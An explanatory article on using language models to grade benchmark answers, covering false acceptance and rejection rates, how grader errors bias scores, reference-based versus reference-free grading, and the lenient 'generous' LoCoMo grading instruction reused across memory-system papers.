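# Using language models to grade benchmark answers: lenient grading and how to validate a grader

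## How a language model grades a benchmark answer, and its two kinds of error

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure and compare AI systems. Many benchmarks ask for free-text answers, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and people cannot read thousands of answers each time somebody tests a new system. Benchmark makers therefore use a second language model, the grader, to mark the answers. Many papers call this model an LLM judge. The grader compares the candidate answer (the text that the system under test wrote) with a reference answer that the benchmark makers consider correct, and marks it correct or incorrect. The published score is usually the share of answers that the grader marked correct, so it depends on the grader's mistakes as well as the system's.

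*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a 1,000-question test of factual recall, includes the full instruction given to its grader. Most of the examples in the instruction use the question "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?", with the reference answer "Malia and Sasha". The four candidate answers below are adapted from those examples, and the middle columns show the marks that two older, mechanical scoring methods would give them.

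| Candidate answer | Kind | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha | Exact | 1 | 1.00 |
| He has two daughters: Malia and Sasha. | Paraphrased | 0 | 0.60 |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan. | Specific but wrong | 0 | 0.86 |
| Barack Obama has two children. | Vague but on topic | 0 | 0.00 |

The first two should pass. The third adds a child who does not exist. The fourth is true but omits the names, which were all the question asked for. A grader may wrongly pass a vague on-topic answer like this because nothing in it contradicts the reference answer, and testers of LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory over long conversations, have measured how often a grader does so. Under Haas and colleagues' instruction, the grader puts such an answer in a third category, "not attempted", which earns no credit.

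*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes a real example of such an answer. The question asked where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, and the reference answer was "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 replied that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, and the human markers marked this wrong.

### From string matching to model graders

Before language models graded answers, programs compared strings. Exact match passes a candidate answer only if it is identical to a listed reference answer after the program has converted both to lowercase and removed punctuation and articles. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate). The paraphrase in the table has seven words,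 three of which match, so its precision is 3/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.60. The wrong answer has four words, three of which match, and its F1 is 0.86. Any pass mark low enough to accept the paraphrase would therefore also accept the wrong answer.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of correct responses to a question. If the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. But in ordinary language the set contains too many paraphrases to list, which makes grading difficult.

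Two studies from 2023 compared string matching with human marking. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues marked by hand the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from a standard question-answering benchmark. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that tended to reply in whole sentences, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by the human marks. More than half of the correct answers that string matching missed meant the same as a listed answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the list held "1995". The ranking of the 12 systems by exact match had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Wang and colleagues found that string matching underrated all five systems they tested, including one that scored 59.2% by string matching and 68.9% by human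 marking.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference string, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

The first model graders were not clearly better than string matching. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Of the InstructGPT answers that people had marked wrong, 47 contained unsupported claims. The InstructGPT grader passed 30 of these, and GPT-4 passed 9. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a grader. It agreed with people on 93.6% of one system's short answers but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long answers, where string matching agreed with people on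 82.3%. These graders are long obsolete, and Chandak and colleagues argue that answer matching, their name for asking a model whether a candidate answer means the same as the reference answer, became viable only with recent models and would have looked far less convincing two years earlier.

### The grading pipeline

A program sends each question to the system under test and stores the reply as the candidate answer. It then builds a second prompt from the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and a grading instruction, and sends this to the grader, which writes a verdict in a fixed format. A parser, usually a few lines of code, finds the verdict in the grader's text and turns it into a number, and the program averages the numbers.

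*Eigen-Agent* (2025), a paper on a scientific question-answering system, reproduces the grading prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The prompt specifies the output that the parser receives. The grader first copies the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there is none. It then explains any difference between that answer and the reference answer, but is told not to solve the problem itself. Finally, it fills in a field with "yes" or "no", treating any ambiguity as "no", and only this field counts toward the score.

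*Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) describes how verdicts become an accuracy score. Each of its three graders writes C (correct) or I (incorrect) and a one-sentence reason. A text-pattern search finds the letter and converts C to 1.0 and I to 0.0, and the accuracy is the mean score over 100 answers. Graders sometimes give no usable verdict. The three model graders that Feng and colleagues ran left about 0.5% of answers without a score, and whoever runs a benchmark has to decide whether to count such answers as wrong, exclude them or send them back to the grader.

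Some pipelines use the grader only on answers that a rule-based check has marked wrong. In the search tasks of *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), exact match runs first, and the grader rechecks only the misses to catch correct answers that are worded differently. A grader used this way can raise the exact-match score but never lower it, so every false pass inflates the result.

Several prominent benchmarks use this pipeline, including OpenAI's SimpleQA (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*) and a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The table gives the set-up described in each benchmark's paper.

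| Benchmark | Questions | Grader | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | A ChatGPT model | Correct, incorrect, not attempted |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | GPT-4.1 | Correct, incorrect, not attempted |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | o3-mini | Yes, no |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Correct, partially correct, incorrect, not attempted |

About three quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are labelled "exact-match", but a language model still grades them so that a fraction can match a decimal. The label is therefore a poor guide to how a benchmark's answers were graded. Graders also change after a benchmark is published. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, for its runs of Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. Most systems' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than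 a point, and one rose by 2.7 points. The same release also updated another benchmark in the index, so the new grader may not account for all of these changes.

The last step, averaging, can magnify a grading error. AA-Omniscience subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, then divides by the total. If its grader marks a wrong answer as correct, the system gains a point instead of losing one, so the error changes the score twice as much as it would if wrong answers scored zero.

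### Two kinds of error

A grader can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. When the score is plain accuracy, every verdict other than "correct" earns zero, so schemes with three or four grades reduce to the same two-by-two table. The numbers here are for a hypothetical system that gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them right.

| | Answer is right (600) | Answer is wrong (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks it correct | 570 right answers accepted | 120 false acceptances |
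| Grader marks it incorrect | 30 false rejections | 280 wrong answers rejected |

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, here 570 of 600, or 95%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 280 of 400, or 70%. The false rejection rate is 1 minus sensitivity (5%), and the false acceptance rate is 1 minus specificity (30%). The denominator for each rate is its column total, which published checks often lack.

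*KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of Korean college entrance exam questions, uses GPT-5 as its grader, though a simple rule can also grade the questions with whole-number answers. On 70,431 answers to those questions, the grader and the rule agreed 99.31% of the time. The grader accepted 351 answers that the rule rejected and rejected 132 that the rule accepted. This is good evidence that a grader can be accurate on short numerical answers. But a false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong answers only, and most of the 70,431 may have been right. If one in ten was wrong, the rate would be about 5% rather than 0.5%.

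A check can also miss one kind of error altogether. To estimate how many SimpleQA questions were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a further person answer 1,000 of them. The grader rejected 56 of these answers, and on reading the 56 the researchers found that 15 were right. Reading only rejected answers can turn up false rejections and nothing else, and their estimate assumes that the grader had accepted no wrong answers. (In a separate reading of 300 graded answers, 100 for each verdict, they disagreed with the grader twice.)

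Not all graders are lenient. On 384 answers that people had checked against the facts, Feng and colleagues' yes/no grader accepted 2.7% of the wrong answers and rejected 19.8% of the right ones. Much of that strictness seems to come from incomplete reference lists, because in the researchers' earlier trials, most of the right answers that such a grader rejected were missing from the list.

### What the errors do to the score

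Write θ for the system's true accuracy and p for the score that the grader will report on average. Right answers make up a share θ of the total and pass at the rate of the grader's sensitivity. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − θ and pass at the false acceptance rate. Adding the two gives the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from, and which they also run backwards to correct a score:

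p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For the 1,000 answers above, p = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69. The system scores 69% on the benchmark although 60% of its answers are correct, and about one in six of the answers that pass is wrong.

Subtracting θ from both sides isolates the error in the score:

p − θ = (1 − θ) × false acceptance rate − θ × false rejection rate

A lenient grader passes some wrong answers, so it has more chances to err when it grades a weak system, which gives many of them. Strict graders fail some right answers and therefore have more chances to err on a strong system. The next table applies the formula to the lenient grader from the invented case and the strict grader that Feng and colleagues measured.

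| True accuracy | Reported by the lenient grader (accepts 30% of wrong, rejects 5% of right) | Reported by the strict grader (accepts 2.7% of wrong, rejects 19.8% of right) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 49.5% | 26.0% |
| 60% | 69.0% | 49.2% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 72.5% |

The lenient grader more than triples the score of the weakest system and is nearly right about the strongest. The strict grader is nearly right about the weakest and scores the strongest too low. The two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy θ equals the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of both error rates. That point is 86% for the lenient grader and 75% in Lee and colleagues' example, where the false acceptance rate is 30% and the false rejection rate is 10%. The reported score is too high below that point and too low above it, so the same grader can overstate the scores of early systems on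 a benchmark and understate those of later, stronger ones.

On a very hard benchmark, even a small false acceptance rate matters. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it. A grader that accepted 2.7% of wrong answers would have given the same score to a system with no right answers.

If a grader's error rates are the same for every system, the formula gives no reason to prefer lenient errors to strict ones. The true gap between two systems is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which depends only on the sum of the two error rates. With the lenient grader above, J is 0.65, so a true lead of 10 points shows up as 6.5, but the order stays the same. Some benchmark makers still consider leniency the safer fault. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark from Brazilian university entrance exams, compared its grader with two human reviewers on 200 individual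 marking criteria. The most common error was passing an answer that the reviewers had failed, which the paper calls the preferable direction of bias for a benchmark that ranks models.

A grader can rank systems in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them, as can happen when one system gives vaguer answers. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers from both. It also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers, which are specific, and 30% of B's, which are vague. A then scores 61% and B almost 66%. Kamalloo and colleagues recorded a reversal of this sort in 2023. By human marks, InstructGPT did better when it had seen sample answers first (75.8%) than when it had not (71.4%). The model grader gave the version with sample answers 67.8% and the version without them 77.1%. The latter's answers tended to be long statements with extra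 claims.

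## Choosing what the grader compares the answer with

A grader's error rates depend heavily on what its prompt contains besides the question and the candidate answer. Most benchmarks use one of four arrangements. The previous section covered two of them, rule-based checking, such as exact match, and answer matching against one reference answer. The third extends answer matching to a list of acceptable answers, or to a list of facts that a complete answer must contain. The fourth is reference-free grading, where the model gets only the question and the candidate answer and has to work out whether the answer is right.

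What the grader compares an answer with can matter more than which model does the grading. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models mark 1,100 claims as supported or unsupported by a source document. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The models' balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claims, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the documents.

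### Rule-based checking

A rule works well when right answers have a standard form, such as a whole number, an option letter or a formula. For mathematics, the MATH-Verify library tests whether two expressions are equivalent, so that 0.5 can match 1/2. A rule gives the same answer the same mark every time and takes almost no compute. A vague on-topic answer usually contains nothing for the rule to match. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the most precise checker was a program that compared answers with the answer key for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

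Rule-based graders reject many right answers when the answers are in words. Feng and colleagues had people check 384 answers, and exact match rejected 82% of the right ones. Searching the answer for the reference string is a looser rule, but it still rejected more right answers and accepted more wrong ones than a yes/no model grader.

These false rejections can also distort comparisons. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) scored ten models on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. Their average accuracy was 52.3% by exact match and 65.8% by a model grader. The models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones by exact match, but only 3.8 points higher by the model grader. A grader that was lenient on Hindi questions would also shrink the gap, so we can't tell from these figures alone which method is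 closer to the truth. Either way, a conclusion about how well models handle Hindi can depend mostly on the grading method.

### Answer matching against one reference

Fact benchmarks commonly give the grader a single reference answer. In *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark similar to SimpleQA, the grader marks an answer correct if it contains the same fact as the reference, even if it adds other information.

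Chandak and colleagues explain why this task should be easier than grading without a reference, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question. In one of their examples, a model must find the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0 J/K, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. A matcher only has to compare 2.89 with 0, but a reference-free grader that leaves out the surroundings will mark the answer correct.

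To measure the difference, the researchers first had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and treated MATH-Verify's marks as the true ones. The table shows how well each method agreed with those marks, measured by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
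| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a model about 400 times smaller was the better grader once it had the reference.

Mathematics does not really need a model grader, so the researchers then turned to two multiple-choice tests with answers in ordinary language: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions. They removed the options, had four models answer freely, and used the correct option as the reference answer. Each model answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions and all the GPQA-Diamond questions, which gave 800 and 792 responses respectively. Two of the researchers marked the responses independently, using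 web search and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had only one correct answer. The analysis kept the questions that met both criteria, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

On both sets, the larger recent matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters came close. Every reference-free grader did worse. More than 80% of the errors made by the two strongest, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, came from accepting wrong answers, even though the instruction said that a response must not be vague. Changing the matcher hardly changed how the tested systems ranked. Running the benchmarks with answer matching cost no more than running them as multiple choice, mainly because models write longer responses when they see options.

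This is strong evidence for answer matching, but only under the study's conditions. The human markers compared each response with the same reference answer that the matchers saw, because few people could have judged the science unaided. Agreement with their marks therefore shows only that a matcher follows the reference, which could itself be wrong. The results also apply only to questions with one correct answer. The researchers did not test whether a system could raise its score by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

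Matching is also the wrong method for some tasks. If a question asks for a network of points and lines that contains a loop, a short program can check for one. A matcher would need every acceptable network as a reference, and would have to recognise the same network when it is drawn or labelled differently. Chandak and colleagues exclude translation, summarisation, theorem proving and coding from matching, and suggest grading against a set of criteria or running the code instead.

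### Grading without a reference

Reference-free grading is attractive because nobody has to write or check reference answers. Its main weakness is that the grader's accuracy depends on whether it can answer the question itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the responses on which the markers reached no consensus, which left 1,036 for testing graders.

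Five of the six models then served as graders. People had already marked these models' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. The margins of error range from about 0.05 to 0.14.

| Grader | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | Same questions: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Same questions: human reference |
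|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that the grader could not answer itself, its marks without a reference were only slightly better than chance. Giving it a human-written reference restored most of the lost accuracy. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models given a reference could accurately grade questions they had answered wrongly. Letting the grader write its own reference did not help. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its agreement with the experts was 0.13 on the questions it had got wrong.

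All five graders are old, and current models would answer many more of these questions correctly. But benchmark makers look for questions that the best systems get wrong, and a grader from the same generation will probably get many of them wrong too. Grading without a reference answer is therefore least reliable on hard benchmarks, which are the ones people most want to use.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human-written references so that they looked the same but reached a false conclusion. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited ones. References from an unrelated question gave 0.50, so the harm came from the plausible errors, not from having an irrelevant reference. Model-written references can contain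 such errors in practice. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. However, when people confirmed that GPT-4o's answers were correct before using them as references, agreement was 0.61, so people can produce a usable set with less work by checking a model's drafts than by writing the references themselves.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found that graders tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference answer. They tested graders in three languages, first checking what each grader knew about the task and then adding the reference answer to its prompt at different positions. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human marks generally agreed with the changes. Quality ratings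 show a similar pattern. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 graders rate responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the ratings bunched near the top of the scale, since most responses look good when read alone.

Reference-free graders can also be too strict. On a set of questions with one right answer each, Kumar and colleagues found that a grader rejected 54% of right answers when it was given the question and the candidate answer, but only 20% when it was given the candidate answer without the question. They suggest that the question led the grader to generate its own answer and use that as the reference. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording. If they are right, a reference-free grader passes answers that match its own and fails the rest, so whether it looks lenient or strict depends on the questions.

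The same grader reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 on these questions with the reference answer, 0.852 with a passage of background knowledge, and 0.645 with neither. The reference answer's lead comes partly from the test's design, because the right answers repeated the reference. The share of wrong answers the grader rejected is a fairer comparison, and it was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage.

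### When the grader overrides the reference

A grader may ignore the reference it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones to test whether 13 graders would follow them. For each question, drawn from one of four factual datasets, they wrote one candidate answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the false reference, then paired both candidates with both references. A grader that follows its instructions should pass the two matching pairs and fail the other two. For random swaps, they used another answer of the same type from the same dataset as the false reference, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of somebody who never played football. For plausible swaps, they used GPT-5 to generate a believable wrong answer, such as another goalkeeper.

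The table shows the share of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most graders did worst. A grader that marked every answer the same way would score 50%.

| Grader | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: false reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
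| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Most of the loss came from the grader rejecting candidate answers that matched the false reference. The cause appears to be the grader's own knowledge, because the loss almost disappeared when the false reference was an answer the grader itself had given. The loss was larger when the false reference was a famous person, and smaller on questions about facts that change quickly, where a model's memory is less reliable.

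Changing the prompt helped only partly. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on random swaps in SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points but reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8.

The paper's figures for GPT-5 suggest that this problem is serious mainly for older and smaller graders, although the paper presents it as a fundamental limitation of model graders. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and at most 1.3 on plausible swaps, which look more like the mistakes found in real benchmarks. Many benchmarks still use older and smaller graders because they are cheap or because changing the grader would break comparisons with earlier scores.

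Overriding a reference gives the system the mark it deserves when the reference is wrong and the grader's own answer is right. Krumdick and colleagues saw graders do this with some of their edited references. But the score then depends on the grader's own knowledge, so changing the grader can change it. Questions about private documents or invented people should cause fewer overrides, since the grader has no prior information about them. For the same reason, the grader cannot detect a faulty reference, and LoCoMo, which uses invented conversations, has errors in its reference answers.

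### When the reference leaves out correct answers

A reference answer can be true but too narrow. Feng and colleagues used answers that had already been marked by whether they agreed with a reference list. When people looked up the facts, they found that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were right, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Some of the right answers that had been marked incorrect named the same thing less precisely than the list did. Others covered more than the list did. For example, the reference for a question about where a river begins and ends gave only the end.

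Their alternative, FactForm, adds facts from outside the reference list. For each question, a model writes up to three Wikipedia searches and condenses the results into a short note. It never sees the candidate answer at this stage, so the candidate cannot influence the evidence. The grader then fills in a fixed form:

1. It records whether the candidate commits to one answer, offers several, or gives none. No answer scores 0 and several score 0.25.
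2. It compares a single answer with the reference list. A match, or a more precise answer that is consistent with the list, scores 1.
3. If there is no match, it consults the note. The answer scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
4. If the note does not settle the matter, a less precise answer scores 0.85 and an incomplete one 0.6. For an answer that differs from every reference, the grader relies on its own knowledge.
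5. It checks for a false statement about the thing asked, which cuts the score to a quarter.

A program turns the form into a score, and the grader's own estimate that the answer is correct contributes a further 10%.

The researchers finalized the method before testing it on 998 new answers, and people then checked 400 of these without seeing the references. FactForm's average error on right answers was 8.2%, against 19.8% for the yes/no grader that saw only the references. On wrong answers it was 7.3%, against 2.7%. Fact-based grading corrected most of the yes/no grader's strictness but gave more credit to wrong answers. By the formula in the previous section, that is a bad tradeoff on a hard benchmark, where most answers are wrong.

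The gain also depended on the reference list. Among answers that the original marks had rejected, FactForm's balanced error (the mean of its errors on right and wrong answers) was 0.156, roughly half that of the graders that saw only references. Among answers that the original marks had accepted, the yes/no grader had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader, FactForm no longer had a lower balanced error than the other methods. FactForm cost $0.0034 per answer against $0.0008, or about $15 rather than $3.50 for a benchmark the size of SimpleQA, so the added risk of a faulty note matters more than the money.

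Whether to credit less precise answers is partly a decision about what the benchmark measures. The human marking rules in *Judging the Judges* (2024) reject "December" where the reference is "December 20", but accept "December 20, in Paris". Chandak and colleagues told their markers to accept an answer only if it contained everything in the reference. FactForm would give "December" most of the marks if its note did not settle the date, and full marks if the note supported "December" as an answer. People need to make this decision before they write the references, because a longer list or a better grader would not remove the need for it.

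A single reference can mislead a grader when answers are long. Kumar and colleagues asked a grader to find errors in news summaries, giving it the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both or neither. The grader wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences with neither, 31% with only the article, 85% with only the human summary and 70% with both. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the grader treated facts missing from the human summary as errors. This result comes from one dataset and one grader, although it held up when the researchers repeated the runs.

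This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as *GPBam* (2026), which tests models on German law exams. Adequate answers to a legal case can differ widely in wording, so its graders see the case and a full reference solution as well as the candidate's essay. A legal solution constrains the answer more than a news summary does, so the graders may handle it better. For long answers, it is safer to break the reference into separate points and mark each one, as BLUEX v2 did with its exam criteria.

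### Which comparison suits which question

The evidence supports a choice by type of question:

| Type of question | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| The answer is a number, an option letter or a formula | The reference, using a rule |
| The answer is code, or an object with a property that a program can test | The required property, by running the test |
| One correct answer that people can word in many ways | One reference that a person has checked, using answer matching |
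| A few different answers are all correct | A list of all of them, where matching any one is enough |
| The question asks for several items | A list of the required items, each marked separately |
| The reference list is old or known to have gaps | The list first, then retrieved facts for answers that do not match |
| A long answer that can take many good forms | The source document or a set of marking criteria |
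| No single answer or set of criteria can be defined | Rewrite or drop the question |

In the first two cases, rules are better than even a very accurate model grader, because a rule cannot override the reference with its own answer and its mistakes are easy to reproduce. It helps to ask systems to put the final answer in a fixed format, and to check a sample of the rejected answers for units or notation the rule does not recognise.

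The table has no row for reference-free grading because checked references are better wherever people can produce them. Where they can't, Kranti and Vajjala recommend first grading a sample both with and without references and comparing the results. A second condition, based on Krumdick and colleagues' findings, is that the grader can answer the questions itself.

Some questions need repair before any of these methods will work. In the earlier example from *The Outsiders*, GPT-3.5's answer, the East Side, is also true in the novel, and the question's wording doesn't restrict the answer to a city. If the question were "In which city and state do the greasers live?", the same answer would be plainly wrong. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question often creates this fault, because the options showed how specific the answer had to be.

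Chandak and colleagues' filter is one way to find such questions. A model first rates whether each question makes sense without its options, which reduced MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to about 5,500. Two people then rate each remaining question from 1 to 5 on whether it is specific and whether it has a unique answer, and keep those that score at least 4 on both. This removed more than a third of the questions they examined in each dataset. The filtering also changed what the test covers, since far fewer questions on law, psychology and history remained than questions with numerical answers. Rewriting questions instead of dropping them keeps more of those subjects, but each rewritten question needs a newly checked reference answer.

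## Writing the grading instruction

A good reference answer is of little use if the instruction lets the grader pass answers that omit most of it. Many papers grade LoCoMo answers with an instruction that allows this. LoCoMo has ten long conversations, each with about 200 questions on what the two speakers said.

### The "generous" instruction and where it came from

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory system for chat assistants, tests it on LoCoMo and prints the grading instruction in an appendix. The grader gets the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, writes one sentence of reasoning and returns CORRECT or WRONG. The instruction gives one example, the question "Do you remember what I got the last time I went to Hawaii?" with the reference answer "A shell necklace". It then tells the grader to be "generous" and to accept a longer answer "as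 long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". A separate rule accepts dates in any format if they refer to the same date or period as the reference answer.

Read literally, the topic rule accepts "You brought back a souvenir", "You bought some jewellery" and "You went shopping for presents on the last day", none of which names the necklace. It even accepts "You got a mug", which is false but on the same subject. In practice, graders are less lenient with specific errors like this one. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs tested the grader on wrong answers, as the next section describes. The grader caught about 89% of specific errors but passed nearly two thirds of vague answers.

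Chhikara and colleagues adapted the wording from *MemGPT* (2023), a paper by Packer and colleagues on an earlier memory system. The *MemGPT* prompt also has the sentence about touching on the same topic, but follows it with six example answers. Three are labeled correct: one that mentions the shell necklace among "so much stuff", one that lists a surfboard, a mug, the necklace and some coasters, and "That cute necklace". Three are labeled wrong: one that mentions only the mug, the same list without the necklace, and an apology for not remembering. The mug answer is wrong even though it is about the same trip and the same shopping, so "topic" must mean the necklace itself. Mem0's printed version omits all six examples, so the grader has only the loose phrase to go by.

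Other researchers soon copied this version. *Memory-R1* (2025) used a shortened form within four months. In 2026 it appeared, with small differences, in *D-Mem* (2026), *Memori* (2026), *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), *DimMem* (2026), *DeferMem* (2026), *MemPro* (2026) and, in November, *MGMem* (2026). *D-Mem* and *Memori* credit Mem0 or its authors. *MemPro* calls it the "LoCoMo Judge Prompt", although LoCoMo's makers did not write it and scored answers by word overlap. Using the same instruction as earlier papers makes scores easier to compare, but it also repeats the same false acceptances in each new paper. Daftari, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognis*, instead graded LoCoMo with separate instructions for each type of question, following LongMemEval, another memory benchmark.

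### Different wording and missing content

Some leniency is reasonable because chat systems answer in sentences, while reference answers are often a few words long, and a date can be written in many ways. *Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026), a paper on another memory system, gives an example. The question was what pets Melanie has, and the reference answer was "Two cats and a dog." The system replied, "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey." Word-overlap F1 gives this reply a low score, but the reply contains everything in the reference and should pass.

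Chhikara and colleagues justify using a model grader with the example of a wrong answer, "Alice is born in July", which has an F1 of 0.60 against the reference "Alice was born in March". They wanted a grader that would detect the wrong month, and they describe theirs as assessing factual accuracy and completeness, among other things. But the instruction never mentions completeness, and its topic rule works against accuracy. They ran the grader ten times on each system's answers and reported the average and the spread. The spread measures how much the verdicts vary from run to run, but it would not reveal a grader that passes the same vague answer every time.

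Mem0's answers may not have needed much leniency about length, because the answering model is instructed to use fewer than five or six words and to give specific dates instead of phrases like "last year". The grader is told to accept "last Tuesday" if it refers to the right date, but it sees only the question and the two answers. It can't work out which Tuesday is meant unless one of them gives the date of the conversation.

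A simple way to tell different wording from missing content is to ask whether someone who had only the question and the candidate answer could write down the reference answer. They could for the pets, but not for "a souvenir".

Gadzhiev and Kislov's second example fails this check. The question was what setback Melanie faced in October 2023, and the reference answer was "She got hurt and had to take a break from pottery." Their system, answering as Melanie, said she had been in "a serious car accident during a family road trip to the Grand Canyon". They call this answer factually correct because "both describe the same injury event", and use it to show that F1 penalizes correct answers that are worded differently.

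The two answers differ in content as well as wording, and share only the words "a" and "to". The candidate answer doesn't mention an injury, pottery or a break from anything, and the reference doesn't mention a car or a trip. People can walk away from a serious accident unhurt, and they can get hurt in many other ways, so these could be two separate setbacks in the same month. Only the conversation could show that they were the same event, and a grader that sees just the question and the two answers would have to assume it. Even if that assumption is right, the candidate gives a cause and omits the consequence in the reference.

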